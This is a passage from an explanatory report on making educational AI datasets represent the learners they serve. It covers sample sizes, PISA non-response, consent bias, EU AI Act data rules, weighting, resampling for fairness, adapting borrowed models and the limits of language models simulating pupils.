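The model's mistakes probably cluster by school, so the ministries have to multiply this by a design effect. If they follow 40 pupils per school and 10% leave, there are 4 leavers per school. With a ρ of 0.1 for the mistakes, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, and they need about 377 leavers in each group, from 95 schools. (The 0.1 is a guess, which a small pilot could replace.) The sample grows very quickly as the gap shrinks:

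| Leavers caught in the two groups | Leavers needed per group | Schools per group | Pupils per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 102 | 26 | 1,040 |
| 80% and 70% | 377 | 95 | 3,800 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,417 | 355 | 14,200 |

These pupils are for testing, so the ministries need others for training. To detect a 10-point gap between urban and rural pupils in each country separately, they would need 570 schools across six groups. Few projects can afford that, so they have to decide early which comparisons matter most. The ministries might settle for detecting gaps of 20 points or more in each country, and look for smaller gaps in the three countries combined.

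A sample can meet a fixed minimum size and still be able to detect only large gaps. With 50 schools and 2,100 students, and the same assumptions about dropout, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. In the trial run before its main survey, PISA aims for 200 answers to each question in a country's largest test language, and at least 100 in any other language that applies to 5% or more of the students. For a question that about half of students get right, that is enough to detect a gap of about 17 points between the two languages. This would expose a badly mistranslated question, but probably not one that is slightly harder in one language.

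Small groups usually need oversampling, which means sampling them at a higher rate than everyone else. Suppose 5% of a country's pupils speak a minority language, and four fifths of them live in a region with a tenth of the country's pupils. A proportional sample of 150 schools with 42 pupils each would include about 315 minority-language pupils. If the team draws 100 schools in that region instead of 15, the sample grows to 235 schools and includes over 1,700 minority-language pupils. A proportional sample would need about 830 schools to include that many.

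However, nearly all of these pupils would come from the same region. Only about 60 would live elsewhere, many perhaps in cities where few classmates share their language, and the model might work differently for them.

### Random draws, quotas and contrasting sites

In a probability sample such as PISA's, every learner in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection. Few education studies use one, as Ren and Chan note, although it is the strongest basis for generalising from a sample to a population. It requires a complete list of schools, and staff who can persuade the chosen schools to take part. The two main alternatives are cheaper:

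| | Probability sample | Quotas | Contrasting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Draws schools and learners at random from a full list | Recruits willing schools until each group has its planned number | Picks a few places that differ in ways likely to matter |
| Cost | Highest | Moderate | Lowest, unless researchers stay at each site for a long time |
| What it allows a team to claim | An estimate for the whole target population, with a margin of error | An estimate that holds only if volunteers resemble the other schools in their group | Whether a model or finding breaks down in certain conditions |

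Quotas guarantee each group the right share of the sample, but only for the characteristics that the team chose. A rural school that volunteers for a dropout study may have an energetic head teacher, who could be the reason for both its good registers and its low dropout rate. A sample with the right number of rural schools could therefore still underestimate rural dropout.

Contrasting sites are useful when a team doesn't yet know what matters. The three ministries might begin with a fishing village, a mining town and a suburb of a capital, where absence probably has different causes. If the model fails in the fishing village, the ministries know it doesn't work everywhere. If it works in all three, that is encouraging, but three sites can't show how often it would fail elsewhere. Each type of place also needs at least two schools, because with only one, nobody can separate the effect of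 the type of place from the effect of the school. A sensible plan is to start with contrasting sites, use the results to choose the strata, and then draw a probability sample.

A team that has to rely on volunteers can still recruit them systematically. It can use software to sort all schools into groups with similar characteristics, then recruit from each group in proportion to its size, starting with its most typical schools.

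It can also measure how closely the result resembles the target. Ren and Chan describe an index that the statistician Elizabeth Tipton proposed in 2014. An analyst estimates, from each learner's characteristics, the probability of being in the sample, and compares how these probabilities are distributed in the sample and in the population. The index runs from 0 to 1:

| Index | Tipton's interpretation |
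|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | The two groups are very similar |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Some similarity, but the sample needs reweighting |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Bias or much larger errors are likely, even after reweighting |
| Below 0.5 | The groups are too different to compare |

The index can make a sample look more representative than it is. For a single yes-or-no characteristic, it is the square root of the product of the sample's and the population's "yes" shares, plus the same for the "no" shares. The essay collection in the second section was 21% rural, in a country where the share is 45%. Its index would be √(0.21 × 0.45) + √(0.79 × 0.55) = 0.97, or "very similar", even though it has fewer than half the rural pupils it should. The index falls when several characteristics are off at once, but it doesn't cover characteristics that nobody measured. It is therefore best read alongside a plain table of groups.

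### What European law requires

In the European Union, a representative dataset is about to become a legal requirement for some educational AI. The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and an annex to the Act lists four uses in education, which Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples for each:

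| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting students or assigning them to schools | Software that evaluates applications | A website that suggests degree courses to school-leavers |
| Evaluating what students have learned | Software that marks tests counting towards a final grade | A pronunciation app whose feedback only the learner uses |
| Assessing what level of education suits a student | A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes | A tool that suggests courses to students based on their own interests |
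| Detecting cheating in tests | Software that monitors an exam by facial recognition | A plagiarism check on homework |

Some systems within these uses are exempt from the rules because they do only a minor task, such as averaging grades that teachers have given. The Commission's examples do not include a dropout model, but one that only prompts a counsellor to visit may be exempt. A dropout model that helps decide which track a pupil enters would probably be covered.

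The current text of Article 10 of the Act requires the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible complete and free of errors (European Commission, *Article 10*). The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and, to the extent that the system's purpose requires it, take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". The summary on the same page, which has no legal force, leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", making the law look stricter than it is.

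The data must therefore fit the place where the system is used. A company that sold an essay grader to Portuguese schools could not rely on the size of its American collection, but it could keep that collection and add Portuguese essays, because the law lets a combination of datasets meet the requirement. It would also have to document where its data came from, what it assumes they measure, and what gaps it has found.

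Article 10 sets no minimum number of schools or learners and does not define "sufficiently". Its requirements about where the data come from and what they leave out are more specific, and a supplier could meet most of them with the kind of audit described in the second section. It is less clear how the article applies to a grader built on another company's language model, since the supplier can control its own test data but usually can't see the text the model learned from.

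The limits on recording sensitive data such as ethnic origin, described in the previous section, make it harder for suppliers to check for bias. Article 10 of the Act used to contain an exception that let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use these systems and to other kinds of AI. The exception still applies only where using the data is strictly necessary, and with safeguards.

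The same law postponed the rules for the four educational uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, considers the new timetable the most important practical change. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline should cover much of the software in state schools, but a private university could keep using an old admissions system without complying until its design changes significantly.

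## How to recruit the learners who are usually missed

A random sample works only if the schools and learners in it agree to take part. For PISA 2025 the United States drew its schools at random, as the rules require, but the OECD published the American results with a warning because too few schools took part, too few of their students sat the test, and too many students were excluded. The OECD could not rule out bias in the scores or determine its most likely direction.

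The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs PISA in the United States, had written in *Supporting Statement Part B* (2023) that schools and students were getting harder to persuade. It planned to draw far more schools than it needed, but this was not enough:

| | Planned or required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 218 planned, 150 required | 144 |
| Students tested | 6,300 required | 4,625 |
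| Students per school | 52 drawn where possible | 32 tested on average |

NCES planned to sample 288 schools and expected about 256 to be eligible. If it kept to that plan, about 56% of the eligible schools took part, below the 85% standard. The 32 students per school are 62% of the intended 52, but the student response rate was probably higher, since some schools have fewer than 52 fifteen-year-olds.

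American schools were reluctant to take part long before 2025. NCES's *International and U.S. Response Rates* reports that 67% of the schools asked in 2012 agreed before NCES brought in substitutes, and NCES's *U.S. Nonresponse Bias Analysis* gives the same figure for 2015. NCES had to check for bias both times, and in 2012 it did so by comparing the participating schools with all the eligible ones. Such a comparison can use only what NCES already knows about every school, such as its size and location, so it can't show whether the schools that refused would have scored differently.

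The OECD calculated that missing schools could have moved the 2025 average by up to 15.4% of a standard deviation, and missing students by up to 15.9%. That is about 15 or 16 points each on PISA's scale, or around 31 if both errors were in the same direction. By the non-response formula from the first section, if 44% of schools are missing, they would have to differ from the rest by 15.4 / 0.44 = 35 points on average to cause an error of 15.4 points. A gap that large is possible if mostly poor or mostly rich districts refused.

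Over 40% of the American students who took the PISA test never received the background questionnaire. The OECD attributes about half of the missing questionnaires to decisions by individual states. The rest probably had causes unrelated to the students, such as a national suspension while the first schools were testing. Chalkbeat, an American education news site, reports that the US Department of Education acknowledged a month-long pause in PISA work that spring, when the government was cutting staff and contracts at the department's research arm. Losing the schools that tested early mostly makes the results less precise, but losing whole states can bias them. Because of these gaps, the OECD did not report American scores by race or family poverty.

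### From 4,135 learners to 234

*Does the Doer Effect Generalize To Non-WEIRD Populations?* (Butler, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to follow one group of learners from sign-up to the final analysis. The data come from a course on simple machines and engineering in northern Uganda, which the non-profit Yiya Solutions designed for young people who were not in secondary or higher education. Between August and December 2022, learners heard lessons on community radio and answered multiple-choice questions by phone.

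Learners could use very basic phones. They dialled a code, chose a quiz from a text menu and kept trying until they answered correctly, while a database recorded each response. The World Bank estimated that in 2020, 46% of adults in rural Uganda owned a phone and only 5% had internet access, so an ordinary online platform would have missed nearly all of these adults. The method also works on a large scale. Butler and colleagues cite a study of 93,819 Kenyan pupils who used a text-message learning service.

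Even so, the course lost most of its learners before the end:

| Stage | Learners | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had a user profile | 4,135 | |
| Enrolled in the course | 2,407 | 58% |
| Tried a practice question | 1,753 | 73% |
| Sat the final exam | 332 | 19% |
| Included in the analysis | 234 | 70% |

About 14% of enrolled learners took the exam, which is typical of open online courses. Most of the others dropped out between the practice questions and the exam, so many of them left for some reason other than the technology failing.

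The "doer effect" is the finding, mostly from North America and Europe, that practising is more strongly linked to better results than reading or listening is. It seems to hold in Uganda too. Learners who answered about 25 more practice questions (one standard deviation) scored about 1 point higher on the 15-point exam. Listening to the radio lessons before practising had no clear link with scores by itself, but the link between practice and scores was stronger among learners who listened more.

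Butler and colleagues also report that practice mattered less for learners with more schooling. The evidence is weak, because the seven education groups averaged 33 learners each and the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

The 234 learners aren't representative of out-of-school youth in northern Uganda, or even of the people who enrolled. They had the use of a phone, could read a menu and stayed for over four months. Half of them answered at least 96 of the 98 practice questions. The analysis leaves out anyone who practised a lot, learned little and gave up, and enough such learners would weaken the link between practice and scores. Learners were asked about their last class at school when they registered, so it should be possible to compare the 234 with the others who enrolled, but the paper describes only the 234.

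Course staff can learn about missing learners by following up a small random sample of them, which costs far less than following up everyone. Suppose interviewers visited 100 of the 2,075 enrolled learners who skipped the exam, gave it to them on paper, and found an average score of 7. The 332 learners who originally took the exam averaged 10.7. The estimated average for everyone enrolled would be (332 × 10.7 + 2,075 × 7) / 2,407 = 7.5, with a margin of error of about half a point.

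### Learners who are offline, absent or out of school

Learners had to read to use the Ugandan menus. Recorded voice messages may reach more learners in places where many can't read, or read only a language that the phone doesn't display well. Butler and colleagues mention an audio course for semiliterate fishermen in South Asia that ran on cheap phones. Speakers of each local language should record the messages, because a learner who struggles with the official language will look weak in every subject.

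Tablets and phones that store answers and upload them later also help, but those that never upload will mostly be in the most remote schools. The team should therefore check the files it receives against the devices it sent out, and collect any missing files in person.

School calendars affect who is present. American students took PISA 2025 between March and May, while Scottish pupils, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, took it in September and October. In a farming district, a visit during the harvest will miss the children who work, and these may be the ones a dropout model most needs to see. Return visits are a cheap remedy:

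| Pupil's usual attendance | Chance of meeting the pupil in one visit | In two visits | In three visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 94% |

These figures hold only if absences are independent from one visit to the next. A pupil who is away for the whole harvest will also miss a second visit the following week, so the visits need to fall in different seasons.

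Taking part also costs learners something, such as phone credit, a bus fare or a day's wages. Participants in the Ugandan course received no money, but those who finished got a certificate. For PISA 2025, NCES offered payments to schools, to the staff who organised the test and to students (*PISA 2025 Field Test Recruitment Materials*, 2023). Payment affects who takes part as well as how many, because a small sum matters more to a poor family. This can help to balance a sample, but a large sum may make a family feel unable to refuse. Covering people's actual costs is a reasonable minimum.

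Many studies exclude disabled learners because testing them takes more time. Norway excluded 10.4% of its eligible students from PISA 2025, according to The Northern Voices, a news site, although some of them may have been left out for poor command of the test language. A company that sells a reading tutor to every school needs to include disabled pupils, so its team should budget for large print, screen readers, sign-language interpreters and longer sessions. It should also record which of these each pupil used, since a slow answer means something different when the pupil is using a screen reader. Asking what a child finds difficult, such as seeing, hearing or remembering, is better than asking whether the child is "disabled", because many families avoid the word and many children in places with few doctors have no diagnosis.

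Children out of school don't appear on school lists, so a team has to find them where they live. The team can pick villages or city blocks at random, visit every household and list all the children. India's ASER survey has tested rural children at home in roughly this way since 2005. A radio advertisement is much cheaper, but it brings in the young people who already want to study. A project could recruit most of its learners by radio and visit households in a few villages to find out how those learners differ from their neighbours.

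### Consent

Consent can skew a dataset even when researchers invite a balanced group. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students’ Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, e-mailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan a hypothetical question about whether they would let the university use their data in learning analytics. Half could opt in, and the other half could opt out. Only 272 (6.8%) answered, and 197 of those agreed.

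White students were more likely to answer than others, and Black students less likely. Among those who answered, the groups did not differ significantly in how many agreed, but only 28 Black students answered, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The published counts also show what would happen if a university treated silence as a "no" or as a "yes":

| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
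|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students e-mailed | 1,108 | 1,104 | 1,104 | 684 |
| Answered | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Agreed, among those who answered | 72% | 79% | 70% | 61% |
| In the data if silence means no | 6.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| In the data if silence means yes | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

When students must opt in, a white student is about two and a half times as likely as a Black student to be in the data. Including everyone who doesn't opt out makes the data almost complete and nearly removes the skew, but only because the university uses the records of people who may never have opened the consent e-mail. Silence is not consent under EU data-protection law, so a European university that relied on opting out would need another legal basis.

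Some of the researchers argued in Inside Higher Ed that rushing to offer opt-outs may hurt students. Their own figures suggest that requiring students to opt in is riskier, at least while most ignore the question. If the university made everyone choose, perhaps 28% would refuse, and nobody knows whether refusal rates would be the same across groups.

The wording of the e-mail may matter too. Of the students who answered, 78% agreed when invited to opt in and 67% when invited to opt out. Li, Sun and colleagues dismiss this difference and report a p-value of 0.39, but the standard test on their counts gives about 0.04, so their figure may have a misplaced decimal point. Confusion could explain part of the gap, because at least one student thought that answering "yes" to the opt-out e-mail meant agreeing.

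The headline of the university's announcement, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), is misleading about women. Women were more likely than men to answer (8.3% against 5.3%), and the women who answered were not significantly more likely than the men to refuse. Florian Schaub, one of the researchers, said in the announcement that students should still have a choice, but that institutions have to adjust their models carefully and set clear policies.

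Among the 119 students who completed the follow-up survey, those who agreed to share their data tended to trust the university more, worry less about how much data it collects, and be more comfortable with instructors using the data. Black students reported less trust in the university, which a better-worded e-mail probably won't change.

People's willingness to share also depends on the kind of data. In *A decade later*, 369 participants watched short videos about learning analytics systems. Their willingness to share data was low overall, especially for emotion detection and eye tracking. A project that asks for everything in one form may therefore lose learners who would have shared their quiz answers. Longin, Briceno and Poquet (2025), in *Data sharing in learning analytics*, found that willingness also depends on the context and proposed interactive consent, in which students discuss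 the question together before deciding.

A parent usually decides whether a child takes part, and requiring a signed form leaves out children whose parents don't return it. Suppose 30% of pupils have parents who can't read the form, and 40% of those parents return it signed, compared with 80% of the others. These pupils will make up only 0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.80) = about 18% of the data. Some pupils live with a grandmother or an older sister, who may not be sure she is allowed to sign. A school can explain the project at a meeting in the families' own language, accept a recorded "yes", and ask the children as well. It should count refusals separately from unreturned forms, because a reminder or a conversation may bring back the unreturned ones.

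### Who controls the data

Critics call research in poorer countries extractive when outsiders collect data there, use it to publish papers or build products elsewhere, and leave little behind. The Ugandan study is open to this charge because all ten authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, while Yiya Solutions, which designed the course and kept the records, was credited in the acknowledgements.

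There is a good reply to this objection here. The researchers didn't ask learners for anything extra, since the course had already taken place for the learners' benefit, and Yiya removed personal details before sharing the records. Refusing to study people also harms them, because schools in their country will then buy software that nobody has tested on anyone like them. But this reply works only if the learners' country gets some of the benefit, so a company that uses Ugandan data to improve a product it sells only in rich countries can't make this argument.

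A fair agreement, made before data collection starts, must give local researchers a say in choosing the questions, control of part of the budget, and authorship if they do an author's work. Their involvement also improves the data, because they know when the harvest is and which questions would embarrass parents. The risk is a "partnership" in which the local team only collects the data and the foreign team analyses them. A simple check is to ask whether the local team could write the next paper if the foreign team left.

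Keeping the data in the country puts them under local law and lets local students use them. They aren't necessarily safer there, since a small university may have unreliable power and nobody in charge of security. An encrypted copy abroad would protect against loss, provided that only the local institution holds the key.

Schools should also get their results back. According to *PISA 2025 FAQ for Schools*, participating American schools receive a report comparing them with similar schools and with other countries if enough of their students took the test. This condition protects against unreliable averages, but schools with many absent students get no report. A short visit to discuss the team's findings, even without scores, would give those schools some reason to take part again.

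A finding can affect people who never took part in the study, so individual consent is not enough. If researchers report that children from one Indigenous people do badly on a test, schools may expect less of every child from that people. Some communities therefore want authority over data about them as a group, including a say in who may use the data, for what purpose and for how long. Ordinary open science, by contrast, aims to make data easy to find and reuse. But community authority slows access, a community's leaders may not speak for its girls or its poorest families, and leaders might block a finding that their schools or an AI product serve some children badly. The research team and the community can reduce this last problem by agreeing in advance which results the team will publish, whatever they turn out to be.

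### Privacy and the data needed to check fairness

The background details that allow a fairness check also make learners easier to identify, especially in a small dataset. The Ugandan analysis used seven levels of education. Adding sex and, say, ten home districts would make 140 combinations for 234 learners, an average of fewer than two learners per combination. Somebody who knew that a neighbour had taken the course could probably find her exam score. But a ministry would need all three details to check whether a model worked for women in one district who left after primary school.

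The Michigan researchers used a workable method, linking each answer to the university's records of gender and ethnicity and discarding the identifiers before the analysis. Because the university already held these details for all 4,000 students, the researchers could compare those who answered with those who didn't, which is impossible when background details come only from participants.

Where no such records exist, a local custodian, such as a university or a community body, can keep the background details in a separate file. Like the MORF system mentioned earlier, it can run outside researchers' analyses and return results only for groups above a minimum size, say 20 learners. That minimum would protect the privacy of a group of twelve deaf pupils, but it would also hide how badly a model works for them. The custodian could interview those pupils or combine their data with data from deaf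 pupils in later years.

### What local teams have built

Some recent datasets come from places that the international collections miss, but they also lose participants. *EDAIL-EduAI-NG* (Olurinola, Folorunso and Owor, 2026) presents an open dataset from a Nigerian programme that teaches educators about AI. It contains 2,239 records from before the training and 1,068 from after it, but only 770 educators, about a third of the original number, could be matched across the two. On average, educators' rating of their own understanding of AI rose from 2.80 to 3.93. If those figures describe the 770, and the other educators gained nothing, the average gain across the whole original group would be 0.39 instead of 1.13. Enthusiasts are probably more likely to fill in a second form, so the true figure may lie between the two.

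Educators who attend AI training are also unlikely to be typical. *Levels of AI awareness and pedagogical skills among Nigerian teachers* used a stratified random sample of 2,586 secondary teachers from all six geopolitical zones, so it describes Nigerian teachers better than a sample of training participants would. One of its measures is a 20-item scale with the same name as the training programme. If the programme used the same questions, comparing the two sets of results would show how unusual the programme's participants were.

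*Dataset on the Effectiveness of a 4-in-1 Pedagogical Model* (Okagbue, Ibanga and colleagues, 2026) also covers all six zones, with records from 571 trainee teachers, but it includes only one college in each, so the effect of a zone can't be separated from that of its college. In India, *Training for Scrutiny Without Cost to Adoption* (Shenoy, 2026) has 122 responses from before a course for teachers and 119 from after it, at two sites in Karnataka. The study lost few responses over the course, but it is small.

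These datasets describe teachers and trainees. *Nigerian Academic Writing Corpus* (Akisanya, 2026) comes closer to learners, with 4,239 theses, student projects and other academic texts from 2005 to 2022, and 6,000 essays written by AI. It is meant to help AI-writing detectors handle Nigerian English. This fills a gap, because detectors trained on other people's English may wrongly flag Nigerian students' work. But the human texts all come from the repositories of two universities, in a country with more than 200. Much of the writing is also finished work that supervisors have corrected, and a first-year student's homework may look different.

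Data on schoolchildren are harder to find than data on adults, probably because adults can consent for themselves and a training course gathers them in one room. One exception is the World Bank's data from a trial of generative AI in Nigerian schools, collected between May and July 2024, which include pupils' test results, their attendance and the group each school was in. An analyst can use the attendance records to see which pupils stopped coming and check whether the AI seemed to help mainly because struggling pupils had left.

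## How far weighting, borrowed data and simulated students can fill the gaps

A team that can recruit few or none of the learners missing from its data can try weighting the data it has, changing the mix of learners on which it trains a model, borrowing a model or records from elsewhere, or using a language model to simulate the missing learners.

### Weighting

Weighting counts some learners more heavily than others, so that each group has the influence its size calls for:

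weight = share in the target population / share in the sample

Suppose half of a country's learners are rural, but a dataset has 900 urban learners and 100 rural ones. Each urban learner gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each rural learner gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If 10% of the urban learners and 30% of the rural ones drop out, the unweighted dropout rate is 12%, and the weighted rate is the correct 20%.

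The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on 100 people. The effective sample size shows how much:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. The loss grows quickly as the rural group shrinks:

| Rural learners among 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
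|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 840 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | None possible | None |

Even these figures are optimistic if the rural learners come from only a few schools. If 50 come from each of two schools, and ρ (the similarity of schoolmates) is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Those 100 learners then give about as much information as six independent ones, yet they determine half the result.

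Analysts often cap large weights as a compromise. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size in the example rises to about 540, but the estimated dropout rate falls to 17.5%. To match several characteristics at once, an analyst can adjust the weights to match the population's total for each characteristic in turn and repeat until all the totals fit. This method needs only the totals, but it can leave combined groups, such as rural girls who speak a minority language, badly represented.

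Weighting assumes that the rural learners in the data resemble those outside it. If all the rural learners in the data use the same tutoring app, the rural part of the weighted data describes only app users. One check is to compare the weighted data with a national figure that the analyst did not use to make the weights, such as the average mark in a national exam. If the two differ a lot, the learners in the data are probably unusual.

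A model may still fail when the weighted data match the target population, because weighting corrects for a different mix of students but not for a different relationship between their characteristics and their outcomes. In the first section's invented country C, where students who rarely use the platform study offline, the weighted estimate of the dropout rate was three times the true rate.

Weights also help in testing a model. If a model is right for 85% of the urban learners and 65% of the rural ones, its raw score on this dataset is 83%, but its weighted score is 75%, which is its likely accuracy across the country.

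### Changing the mix of the training data

A developer can also change the mix of training data by leaving out some records from the larger group or copying records from the smaller one. Including a record five times has much the same effect as giving it a weight of 5, and adds no new information.

Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, tested what the mix does to a model's mistakes. Their models predicted whether American students would be in the top half of their year in ninth-grade mathematics. The larger of their two datasets was nationally representative, with over 20,000 students from 940 schools. A model trained on it was right for 75% of students in both groups, but it made different mistakes:

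| | White and Asian students | Black, Hispanic and Native American students |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated, among those in the bottom half | 30% | 18% |
| Underrated, among those in the top half | 21% | 37% |

If a school used the model to assign students to advanced classes, it would turn away far more of the capable students in the second group.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models on eleven datasets of the same size, in which the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the proportion of students the models overrated fell from about 40% to 10%, and the proportion they underrated rose from about 20% to 50%. This happened both for these students and for the others, while accuracy changed by no more than 5 percentage points in either group.

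This happened because 57% of the white and Asian students were actually in the top half, compared with 38% of the others. As the others' share grew, the training data contained fewer high scorers, so the model predicted high scores less often. It ranked students almost identically whatever the mix, so changing the mix had much the same effect as moving the cut-off.

Training only on white and Asian students produced the smallest gaps in error rates. Jeong and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing the mix of students in the training data to reduce such gaps, but a school could get nearly the same result by keeping all the data and lowering the cut-off, which is easier to explain and undo.

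Neither method closed the gap. Removing the five predictors that revealed most about race, such as first language and family income, reduced the gap in underrating from 16 points to 11 and hardly changed accuracy. Jeong and colleagues brought the gaps close to zero only with methods that used a student's race when making the prediction, and many schools could not or would not use race this way.

Later tests of resampling have had mixed results. Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Fairness of Course Success Prediction Models*, trained four kinds of model on three IT courses at an Australian university. None was consistently fair across the courses, and balancing the demographic groups and outcomes was not enough to make them fair.

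Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* with two small datasets, one from a university algebra course and one from the tug-of-war game TugLet. They sorted students by how they worked and duplicated records from the rarer types, which reduced bias without demographic information. This could suit countries that restrict the recording of ethnicity. As in Cock's later study of TugLet players, bias did not always come from having too few students in a group.

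In Gayed's essay-grading test, the mix of training essays didn't explain which groups the model underrated, so adding more essays from those groups might not have helped.

The way a developer measures fairness can also hide a failure. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses a student dataset with three outcomes. The gap between men and women in the model's predictions was 0.21 when all three outcomes were kept separate, but ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 when they were reduced to a yes-or-no question, depending on the question. Copying records to balance the outcomes did not remove this problem.

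Resampling has failed if it only exchanges one kind of error for another. To check, the developer should compare each group's AUC before and after resampling. If a group's AUC hasn't changed, the model ranks that group's learners no better than before.

### Adjusting a borrowed model

When a team has only a few local outcomes, it can start with an imported model and change as little of it as necessary. The number of local learners it needs depends on how much it changes. The simplest adjustment corrects the overall level of risk. A further one also estimates a slope, b:

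local log odds = a + b × imported log odds

The log odds are the logarithm of the odds of dropping out. If b is 1, the predictors are as informative locally as they were abroad. If b is 0.5, they are half as strong, and if it is near 0, the imported model is useless locally. The most thorough adjustment re-estimates every predictor's weight.

Here are rough numbers for a place where 14% of learners drop out and a model with 20 predictors:

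| What the team adjusts | What this can repair | Local learners with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The level | A different overall dropout rate | About 200, to know the rate within 5 points |
| The level and the slope | Predictors that are all weaker or stronger by the same factor | About 1,000, to know b within 0.2 |
| All 20 weights | Predictors that have each changed in their own way | At least 1,400, by the rule of thumb of ten dropouts per predictor |

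The second row assumes that the model's log odds have a standard deviation of 1. All three rows assume that learners are independent of one another, so a sample from a few schools has to be larger. Adjusting the level also leaves the ranking of students unchanged, as the results from the two German universities showed.

Instead of keeping or replacing an imported weight, developers can combine it with a local estimate. Suppose frequent absence has a weight of 1.0 in the imported model, and earlier work suggests that this weight typically varies by about 0.5 between countries. A small local sample gives 0.2, with a standard error of 0.5. The two figures are equally uncertain, so the best compromise is their average, 0.6. With four times as many learners and the same local estimate, the standard error would be 0.25, the local figure would count for 80%, and the compromise would be 0.36. This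 works only if the new country is no more unusual than those in the earlier work.

The benefit of local data varies. Dembele and colleagues' Bambara reading software improved greatly with 1.6 hours of local recordings. It had more room to improve because its original recordings included few children reading aloud. At the four American universities, adding local data to the borrowed models brought no benefit.

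Researchers should test every adjusted model against a simple local model, using schools that were not used to train either model. If the simple model does as well, the adjusted model offers no improvement.

### Borrowing records

A team can also add records from other places to its own. The clearest warnings about this come from hospital data. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's records often made a model worse for the group it already served worst. This happened even when the researchers tested the model at the hospital that supplied the added records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from three other hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, probably because the samples were small.

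*When More is Less* attributes the problem to misleading correlations that appear when two sources are combined. Something similar could happen with the two German universities, because one had far more at-risk students than the other. In a pooled dataset, anything that reveals which university a student attends, such as slide clicks that only one university records, would predict failure. The model could then score well by recognising universities and still be poor at identifying struggling students within each one.

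When records can't legally leave an institution, researchers can send their analysis to the data, as in MORF. In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same starting model to every institution. Each institution trains the model on its own records and returns the changed weights. The coordinator then averages the weights and sends the result out for another round.

The universities in Gardner and colleagues' study exchanged model weights only once, but the researchers also review medical studies in which repeated exchange was more useful. A model that outlines brain tumours did worse at nine of ten institutions when they simply imported it, while training it jointly could work about as well as pooling the images.

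These methods remove a legal obstacle, but they can't add learners whom no institution recorded, and the institutions still have to agree on what each column means. The usual way of averaging updates also gives large institutions more influence. If one university has 30,000 students and another has 1,000, the smaller one contributes about 3% of each update. Adding random noise can stop outsiders from reconstructing student records from the model's weights, but Gardner and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of protection can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Each institution should therefore check how well the shared model works for each group of its own students.

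### Simulated students

Language models can answer questions in the role of a student at very little cost. Developers use them to try out test questions and practise tutoring, and one of the first grants from the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program funded work on simulated students.

The most detailed recent test, *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), used 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 in Norway. Balog and Bakken told six models to answer the same questions in the role of a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who sometimes makes mistakes. The pupils got 69% right, and the models got 96% to 98%. The spread of pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model. The strongest models were the least realistic, so newer models probably won't solve the problem by themselves.

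Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could remember. In one version, it wrote down up to four facts from the text and had to answer without seeing the text again. In another, it saw the question first and chose up to two relevant facts. Here are the results for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta:

| | Distance from real pupils' average score | Correlation with which questions real pupils found hard |
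|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 3 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 31 points | 0.41 |
| Llama, told to act as a fifth-grader | 28 points | 0.24 |
| Llama, with four facts from the text | 4 points | 0.30 |
| Llama, with two facts chosen for the question | 24 points | 0.46 |

With its memory limited to four facts, Llama had nearly the same average score as the children but got different questions wrong. Random guessing matched the pattern of difficulty better, presumably because both children and guessers do worse on questions with several boxes to tick than on true-or-false ones. Balog and Bakken are right that the memory limit makes the scores more realistic, but the simulation would be little help to a teacher trying to find the hard questions.

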